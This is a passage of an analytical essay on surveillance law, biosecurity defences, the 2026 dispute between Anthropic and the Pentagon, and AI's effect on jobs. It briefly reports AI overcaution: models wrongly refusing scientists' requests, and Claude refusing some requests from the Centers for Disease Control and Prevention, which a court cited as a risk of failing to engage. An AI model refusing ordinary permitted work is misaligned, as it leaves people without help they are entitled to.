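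The oversight board judged the Section 702 programme valuable in a second report in 2014, when more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it. The programme is probably valuable partly because its analysts start with a particular foreign target instead of everyone's records. But officials have also used it for other purposes. In November 2026, more than two dozen groups told Congress in a letter that agencies had used Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*.

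FBI Director Kash Patel says more than 99% of the bureau's searches now follow the rules. An opinion article, Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, replies that a court, in an undisclosed ruling, criticised the government for using filtering tools to search for Americans without logging the searches. If so, Patel's figure leaves out the searches most likely to be improper.

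Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Keep Pushing* that Congress had passed a ten-day extension in April while members of both parties held out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant to read Americans' messages. The House then voted 235–191 to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate voted 52–47 against taking up the bill.

Even so, the surveillance continues under existing court orders, which let the agencies collect messages until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected, but warned that internet companies might start refusing to cooperate. Some senators want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate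 vote on warrants.

Section 213 of the Patriot Act, a less famous power that lets police search a home and tell the owner only afterwards, drifted furthest from its purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation counted 11,129 requests to courts for these searches in 2013, of which only 51 concerned terrorism. Section 213 never had an expiry date, but Sections 215 and 702 did, so Congress had to debate them again. Three laws are a small sample, but they suggest that a new power to monitor people for biological plots should expire unless legislators vote to keep it.

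### Readers who stayed away

Surveillance can also affect people whom officials never contact. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, tested this in *Chilling Effects* (2016) by comparing monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Visits had been rising, but they dropped by about 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and then kept falling. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop.

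Penney could not identify the readers or ask why they had stopped, and changes in the news may explain part of the decline. Still, the timing makes fear of surveillance a likely cause. Since terrorists are so rare, nearly all the readers who stayed away must have had innocent reasons for their curiosity.

### When an AI company tells the police

People reveal far more by talking to a chatbot than by opening an encyclopedia article. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it sends conversations to human reviewers if a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that it may inform the police if the threat is imminent.

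OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. After The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban, OpenAI said it would report such users to the police more readily.

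It is hard to blame the company for that, but a lower threshold also means more mistakes. Among 500 million chatbot users, software as accurate as that in the base-rate example would wrongly flag about 500,000. Human reviewers could clear many of these people, but only by reading their private conversations. Companies are also pushed mostly towards reporting more users, because a failure to report a killer is widely publicised, whereas a frightened user whom police visit by mistake may never tell anyone.

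Blocking an answer is a much smaller intrusion than calling the police. Dangerous and ordinary research often use the same methods, as the computational biologist David Kainer points out in Zaobao, so a model may wrongly refuse a scientist's request. The scientist then loses some time but does not face a police visit. A company can therefore block requests on fairly weak suspicion and report users only on strong evidence.

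American law gives users little protection when a company volunteers information. The Constitution's limits on searches apply to the government, and companies may hand over messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone's life is in danger. If a law instead required AI companies to scan every conversation for the police, courts might treat the scanning as a government search.

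Monitoring also misses anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Careful attackers could switch to one, and the company would then be monitoring mostly people who had nothing to hide or had not thought to switch.

### Defences that involve less spying

A government can protect people from a biological attack without knowing who is planning it. Some defences control materials or knowledge, and others limit how far a disease can spread.

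| Defence | Who loses some privacy or freedom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Customers who order DNA | Attackers can look for a supplier that does not screen |
| Safeguards on AI models | Users who ask about dangerous biology | Some users get around them, and open-weight models can run without them |
| Background checks in certain laboratories | The staff | They miss people who work elsewhere |
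| Early detection of disease | Almost nobody, if laboratories test pooled samples such as sewage | It works only after people are infected |
| Disinfecting indoor air | Nobody | It is expensive to install widely and does not stop every route of infection |

Screening synthetic DNA resembles the last row of the earlier table because it checks a small group of customers instead of the whole country. A supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and confirms who is buying. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. When he wrote in January 2026, no federal rule required American suppliers to screen. According to a notice in Homeland Security Newswire, the US government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

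Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND recommends combining several layers of defence: restricting access to AI tools, screening materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. If each of four layers independently stopped half of the attempts that reached it, only about 6% would get through. In practice, more would succeed, because someone who can evade one layer is probably better than average at evading the next. Such work costs little by the standards of AI. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, much less than the $1.1 trillion a year that Bostrom's tags would cost worldwide.

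Amodei expects less from defences that act after an attack. He argues that a virus spreads by itself, while governments have to organise tests, vaccines and treatments for huge numbers of people. That is a good reason not to rely on vaccines, but it applies less to air disinfection. Far-UVC lamps, which use a kind of ultraviolet light to kill germs in occupied rooms, would already be running when the attack began. They might also reduce ordinary flu, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

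These measures could still become tools of surveillance. A list of everyone who has ordered DNA would identify many of a country's biologists, and a government could demand it for reasons unrelated to terrorism. Suppliers could limit that danger by deleting the records of harmless orders after a fixed time.

Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures of this kind, including better disease monitoring and air filtration. He warns, correctly, that they protect only against dangers somebody has foreseen. No DNA supplier could have stopped a bomb made of glass and a battery. But a government that builds mass surveillance to guard against an unknown weapon that may never appear accepts the familiar danger that a later government will use it against its opponents.

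## Can tools built against foreign rivals be turned on a democracy's own citizens?

Democracies have reasons besides terrorism to build such tools. The American armed forces and intelligence agencies also want AI that can read intercepted messages, find targets and plan operations against countries like China, and the same software would work on Americans. The law forbids some domestic uses. Cost and the need for many people to cooperate have prevented much of the rest, but AI reduces both.

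### The cost of listening

Computers long ago made it cheap to track whom people call and where they go. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, points out that eavesdropping remained expensive because somebody had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them.

If 300 million people each spent 20 minutes a day talking in public, they would produce 100 million hours of speech a day. Listening to all of it would take 12.5 million people working eight-hour days. If software could transcribe and summarise an hour of speech for ten cents, the work would cost about $3.7 billion a year, not counting the microphones. That is less than 4% of the roughly $100 billion that the United States spends on intelligence each year.

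The need for so many listeners would also have been a safeguard. Amodei worries that because AI tools need so few operators, a government could use them to get around the rules and customs that normally stop an army from turning on its own country.

### What the Fourth Amendment leaves out

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a warrant. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment protects what people try to keep private, even in a public phone booth, but not what they knowingly expose to the public. Amodei therefore thinks the government could probably record everything people say on street corners.

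He may be too pessimistic. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone-location records, even though anyone in the street could have seen him go by. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that Baltimore police needed a warrant to retrace people's movements from aerial photographs covering about 90% of the city. Courts might apply the same reasoning to recording a whole country. But the 2021 ruling passed by only 8–7 and binds only five states. Courts are also slow to stop a programme they don't know about, as the seven years of secret telephone-record collection showed.

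Buying data is a bigger gap. *Carpenter* limits what the government can demand from a phone company, but agencies have taken the view that it does not apply to data anyone can buy. Many phone apps sell their users' locations to brokers, who resell the data. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it had bought such data and searched Americans' records five times in two and a half years without a warrant. In a letter Wyden released in January 2024, the National Security Agency, which like the Defense Intelligence Agency is part of the defence department, confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic.

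Analysts had to choose each search, and five searches in two and a half years is hardly mass surveillance. AI could study every phone in the database, work out who sleeps at which address and list everyone who attended a protest. A panel advising the director of national intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that purchased data covers nearly everyone and can be as sensitive as information agencies once had to collect one target at a time.

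The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 is the main law barring the armed forces from law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. In September 2025, a federal judge found that the Trump administration had broken the Act by using troops in Los Angeles, and the government appealed.

The Act has large exceptions. The president can invoke the Insurrection Act, and a state's governor can use the National Guard. The armed forces may also lend equipment to the police and share information with them. Most importantly, the Act restricts who enforces the law, not what software they use. Immigration officers are civilians, so they can use a program first written to find insurgents.

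### What Anthropic refused to allow

These gaps became important in 2026, when the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. The best public account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on the two sides' emails.

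American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other American AI companies received contracts of the same size. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and hack foreign targets, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

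The Pentagon had accepted those bans and given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force. In autumn 2025, it asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

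Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met him on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

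Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here." Michael was the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, and he had written the memo justifying the designation.

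Other companies were more willing. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreements covering the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI announced its deal just as Anthropic's collapsed. It agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement still excluded domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Amodei told his employees that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". A contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance would add nothing to the law, so how much OpenAI's exclusion protects people depends heavily on definitions that the public has mostly not seen.

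### Why the government wants to decide for itself

The government has a good argument that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use AI. Voters can remove a president, but not the head of Anthropic. Aircraft makers do not choose which targets their planes bomb. A company that can forbid the use of its AI for surveillance could also forbid its use in defending an ally, perhaps because the company wants to sell to the attacker.

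Commanders also need to know that their software will work. Michael told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of the two bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The court order does not establish what concerned the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

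All of this is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which nobody disputes it may do, but it doesn't justify forbidding a company that makes military uniforms to use Claude for its accounts. The democratic argument also assumes that Congress has decided which kinds of AI surveillance to permit, in which case Anthropic would be overruling the voters' representatives. But Congress wrote most of the relevant laws before this technology existed, so "all lawful uses" includes some that legislators never considered.

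By refusing, Anthropic drew attention to the problem but probably did little to prevent the surveillance it feared, because its terms covered only its own models and the Pentagon had eight other suppliers by May. The dispute was about what a contract would permit, not about any known case of the Pentagon using Claude to spy on Americans.

### Two designations, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

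| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whom it covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | Any person who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes, so it violated the First Amendment | No, Anthropic lost the work because it refused a contract term |
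| Result | Anthropic won on most claims, including the ban on contractors | The Pentagon won 2–1 and can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic had a hidden way into models the Pentagon was already using. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic.

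The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas ruled that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is also manipulation, even if Anthropic does it with "noble intentions". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because only the 2010 provision requires a bad motive.

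According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the commercial model, not the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

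The reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat. Seventeen former security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, made a similar argument in an October brief. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they call the designation a pretext because Hegseth announced it four days before formally determining that there was a risk.

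On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the ruling affects every company selling AI to the armed forces. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out until it does.

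Michael said on CNBC that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms forbid weapons development, though RedState, a critic of the company, lists that among the uses Anthropic allowed. Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. News reports in the California case indicate that the National Security Agency and NASA began using its Mythos model in the spring.

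### What agencies already do at home

Immigration agencies and the police have used AI on people in the United States for years, and some of the tools have a military or intelligence background. In April 2025, Palantir, a data-analysis company whose early customers included American intelligence agencies, won a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to contract documents, ICE ordered a system to help it choose whom to deport and track who has left. The documents don't show how often the system points officers to the wrong person.

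Citing leaked emails, 404 Media reported in June 2025 that ICE officers could use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone's face and search government databases for a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, later said ICE had told his staff that officers could trust a match over a birth certificate. If that is true, officers could detain a citizen because of a software error. But this is an opposition politician's account, and it does not show how often officers have trusted a match over a birth certificate.

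The evidence that AI was used against foreign students is also incomplete. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search students' social media and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In September, a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. But an official had testified that many of the names came from a private website, so the case does not show that AI picked the people targeted.

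Mistakes by the police are better documented. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a security video. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed to stop arresting people on a facial recognition match alone. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited facial recognition to searches for particular suspects in serious crimes. The Washington Post found in 2025 that a private camera network had nevertheless been scanning faces in the street and sending alerts to officers' phones. The police suspended the alerts after the newspaper began asking questions.

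None of this amounts to surveillance of the whole population, but the New Orleans case shows that a legal limit can fail if nobody checks whether officers obey it. Though the rule was clear enough, the police got around it by letting somebody else run the cameras.

### Can power concentrate without bad intentions?

According to Judge Lin, officials in the Anthropic case wanted to punish a critic. Anton Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that power could become dangerously concentrated even if officials were only trying to keep people safe.

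States have always taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, he writes, and frontier AI now does. Once officials see a real danger, they reasonably ask what happens if someone copies the model through its public interface, gets around its safeguards or steals it from a badly guarded data centre. Companies can answer only that this probably won't happen soon, which is not good enough for an intelligence official. So the government limits who may use the best models, discourages open-weight releases and moves decisions to the security agencies. Developers comply even where no law requires it, partly because they fear something worse and partly because they share the concern. Each step is reasonable, but officials reverse few of them completely.

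Leicht thinks such control could last. Governments failed to restrict encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software, but AI depends on chips and large data centres, which are easier to control. A government with the best AI could also use it to watch for anyone building a competitor.

He still thinks governments should take control of some of this, and the events of 2026 support him. A company whose agents can break into other firms' computers endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Only a state can protect a data centre from a foreign intelligence service or require every developer to improve its security. Leaving such decisions to companies would also concentrate power in the hands of unelected people.

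His answer is to divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside organisations. The United States already divides control in some of these ways. In June, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on two Anthropic models after only 18 days, and Judge Lin struck down most of the campaign against the company. Both are signs that the government is less united than a complete lockdown would require. The Washington ruling counts against this, because it makes it riskier for a supplier to refuse the Pentagon anything.

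### Where Amodei's line is clear and where it is not

Amodei's rule against using AI in ways that would make a democracy more like its adversaries settles some cases that the law leaves open. A government that follows it may use AI to study a foreign army's radio traffic, but not to record every street conversation at home, even if the courts would allow that.

The rule is less helpful for ordinary policing. Chinese police use facial recognition to catch thieves as well as dissidents, so an American detective who uses it to find a murder suspect is doing what police in an autocracy also do. The difference is whether a judge approved the search, whether the suspect can challenge it in court and whether a newspaper can report it. A better test would be whether the people being watched can find out about the surveillance and make it stop.

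The rule also does little for foreigners, because Anthropic's contract protected only Americans from mass surveillance. An allied government could make the same promise to its own citizens, spy on Americans instead, and trade the results. Amodei suggests that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, which would protect everyone, but no government has proposed this.

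Autonomous weapons are a harder case because a democracy might need them for its defence. In the contract talks, Anthropic objected to them mainly because current models make too many mistakes. Better models will weaken that objection, but they won't resolve Amodei's deeper fear that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's consent.

An illegal order is more likely to succeed when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose each person who receives the order has a 1% chance of refusing or exposing it. If the order needs 1,000 people, the chance that all of them go along with it is about 0.004%. If it needs five, the chance is 95%. Adding five more loyal officials would only reduce this to 90%. Adding two people from outside the executive instead, each with a 50% chance of refusing, would reduce it to 24%. Real people influence one another, so the figures are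 only illustrative, but they support Amodei's suggestion that other branches of government may need a direct role in overseeing such weapons.

AI for strategic planning is even harder to restrict. An AI that advises on how to divide an enemy alliance could also advise a president on how to divide the opposition, and outsiders wouldn't see either request. A ban would give up a military advantage, and compliance would be nearly impossible to check. Keeping a permanent record of every request, which a committee of Congress that includes the opposition could inspect, would sacrifice much less of that advantage and might discourage a president from asking how to postpone an election.

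### Laws that could close the gaps

Each of the main options would deal with only part of the problem.

| Measure | What it would restrict | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Buying personal records that agencies would otherwise need a court order to get | Recordings made in public and data the government already holds |
| A warrant rule for AI analysis of whole populations | Searching everyone's speech or movements, wherever the data came from | Searches that an agency manages to hide |
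| A law requiring several approvals for autonomous weapons | A drone attack ordered by one person | A conspiracy among everyone whose approval is needed |
| Terms set by AI companies | Uses of that company's models | Uses of any other model |

Of the three laws, only the first has a detailed text that has passed a chamber of Congress. The House approved it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The warrant rule would do the most to address Amodei's example. He supports new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, but has not proposed any wording. An amendment would need approval from two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states.

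The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The European Union has gone further on policing, with an AI Act that has limited police use of live facial recognition in public to a short list of purposes since February 2025. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, so it would not have settled the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

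Any new law would also need someone to enforce it, and American oversight has weakened. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had exposed how little the telephone-records programme achieved. The board then had too few members to act. Congress could let courts review AI searches directly and give judges their own technical experts, so a president could not end oversight by firing a few people.

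A law could also resolve half of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If Congress banned using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and the company could accept the government's wording on that point.

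## Is AI disrupting work enough to cause political anger?

All of these laws would have to pass Congress, which answers to voters, and Amodei fears that economic disruption could leave voters too angry to support patient policy. At the end of 2026, the disruption is still small. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for some kinds of office work, but American unemployment is low, and far more people fear losing a job to AI than have lost one.

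### Why AI might differ from earlier machines

New machines have usually destroyed some jobs while creating others. Amodei has several reasons to doubt that AI will follow this pattern. In about two years, he writes, AI models went from struggling to finish a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, and people cannot retrain that quickly. AI is also improving at many kinds of mental work at once. A farmhand who lost work to a machine could move to a factory, but a financial analyst who retrains as a lawyer may find that AI can already do legal work too. Finally, people have usually kept the tasks that a new machine did badly, or moved into jobs that it made possible, but AI developers can find out what their models do badly and train the next model to do it.

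Many economists expect a slower and milder change, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. Goldman Sachs estimates from a Census Bureau survey that 25% of American business establishments use AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Amodei accepts that adoption is slow, which is why he allowed up to five years for his forecast about entry-level jobs, but he says this only delays the disruption. Even so, a delay matters, because retirements can account for most of the decline when an occupation shrinks by half over 30 years, whereas most of the people who leave will not have wanted to if it happens in three.

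When work gets cheaper, demand for it can also grow. If AI lets a programmer do twice as much, a company needs half as many programmers to write the same amount of software. But if lower prices lead customers to buy three times as much software, the company needs 50% more programmers than it did before AI.

Economists also point to comparative advantage, the idea that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. Suppose an hour of computing power can check 1,000 contracts or draft 100 letters, while a person can do one of either in an hour. For each letter it drafts, the AI leaves ten contracts unchecked. If computing power is scarce and a checked contract is worth $5, a person's work drafting letters is worth up to $50 an hour. But if chips become so plentiful that an hour of computing power costs $1, the AI can draft a letter for one cent, and nobody will pay a person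 more than that. Comparative advantage means people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee they can live on the pay. Amodei makes a similar objection.

The economists' replies describe today's AI well, but they are weaker for the powerful AI Amodei has in mind, because that AI could also do the extra work that new demand creates.

### Anger about wealth

People could keep their jobs and still be angry about who gets the money from AI. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei's warning about personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence that would come with them. He compares them with the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's fortune, which equaled about 2% of US output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had more than that when Amodei was writing. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but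 each would still keep more than $4 billion.

Concentrated wealth would also make it harder to compensate people for lost work. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people living on it could not strike for more. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather spend the revenue on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). He argues that workers get better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them.

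There seems to be no good study of whether AI fortunes, as opposed to AI job losses, change how people vote.

### American jobs at the end of 2026

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4%, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The rate fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce that month. The country also needs fewer new jobs than it used to, since immigration has fallen and many baby boomers are retiring. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that only 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the last week of November, the fewest since 1969, although the Thanksgiving holiday probably lowered the count.

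Few layoffs have an obvious connection to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of American jobs, and fewer than the number of people who claimed benefits in that one quiet week. The count may be too high, because a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that its sales are weak, or too low, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring. It also varies greatly by month, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The November count included large cuts at Procter & Gamble and Allstate, and both companies hinted that AI was a reason. Until then, according to Marketplace, companies that blamed AI had mostly been in the technology sector.

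AI is also creating work. Goldman Sachs estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs beyond the industry's usual trend since 2022, but a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US cited by Irwin and Brown. The report also says that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. Only the 1.5 million figure depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could explain part of the 700,000 decline.

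The Yale Budget Lab, which studies economic policy, and the Brookings Institution looked for a broader change by comparing how quickly the mix of American occupations shifted after the arrival of computers, the internet and ChatGPT. The shift in ChatGPT's first 33 months did not look unusual, according to Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a Yale analysis in October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

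### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is hurting anyone's job prospects concerns people aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young employment in the exposed groups 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

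Companies hired fewer of these workers but did not dismiss them faster than other young workers, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that AI put 19% of them out of work. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, and experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, as we would expect if AI were replacing beginners.

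The comparison is between people in different occupations, so something other than AI that affected office jobs could have caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternative explanations. The table shows how far, in percentage points, employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

| What the analysis adjusts for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
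|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for education may be a mistake, though. AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' education, the adjustment correctly removes another possible cause of the gap.

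The ADP records may also exaggerate the problem, since they overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in those records but only 2.2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Economists at the Dallas Fed found a small decline for young workers in another national survey and think it explains little of the rise in overall unemployment.

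In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), Cleveland Fed economist Kaymak studied unemployed people rather than company payrolls. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find work, not because they are losing jobs faster. This supports the idea that hiring is the problem, though it does not show why employers are hiring less. Sweden has a similar pattern. From November 2022 to July 2026, the number of unemployed people rose by 47% in the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI and by about 10% in moderately exposed ones, according to Social Europe's *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment*. However, an economic downturn also began in 2022, and the union economists behind the analysis do not claim that AI caused the rise.

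### Is remote work the real cause?

Most jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Managers may find it harder to supervise and teach beginners remotely, and so prefer to hire experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this explanation with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

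Lambert and Schindler compared occupations that were more and less exposed to AI and to remote work. Analyzed separately, each seemed to reduce the junior share of new hires by about five percentage points by 2025. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often so much that they could not distinguish it from zero.

The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI (Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026)).

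Remote work still does not explain the ADP results, as the table shows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data or from how each team defines a junior worker. Lambert and Schindler use data from online résumés that stop in 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI. They also measure the balance between junior and senior hires, which does not show whether companies are hiring fewer people overall.

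### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI were keeping graduates from finding work, the effect should show up in the summer, when most of them start looking. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. This group's unemployment rate was 7.3% in June to August 2026. In the previous four summers, it had ranged from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026).

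Fairlie and Wu also found that unemployment had not risen significantly faster among these graduates than among older graduates or young people without a degree. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but it could miss a gradual decline. Three of the four earlier summers came after ChatGPT's release, so if AI was already hurting graduates in 2024, the summer of 2026 would not stand out. Someone with a finance degree who takes a job in a café also counts as employed. This study and the ADP one may therefore both be right, since the number of young people in less exposed jobs grew. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may have been the first year when enough employers used AI for its effects to show, and warn that later graduates could fare worse.

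AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from the effects of remote work and education. The evidence that it has raised unemployment across the economy is weak.

### What happened when machines took jobs before

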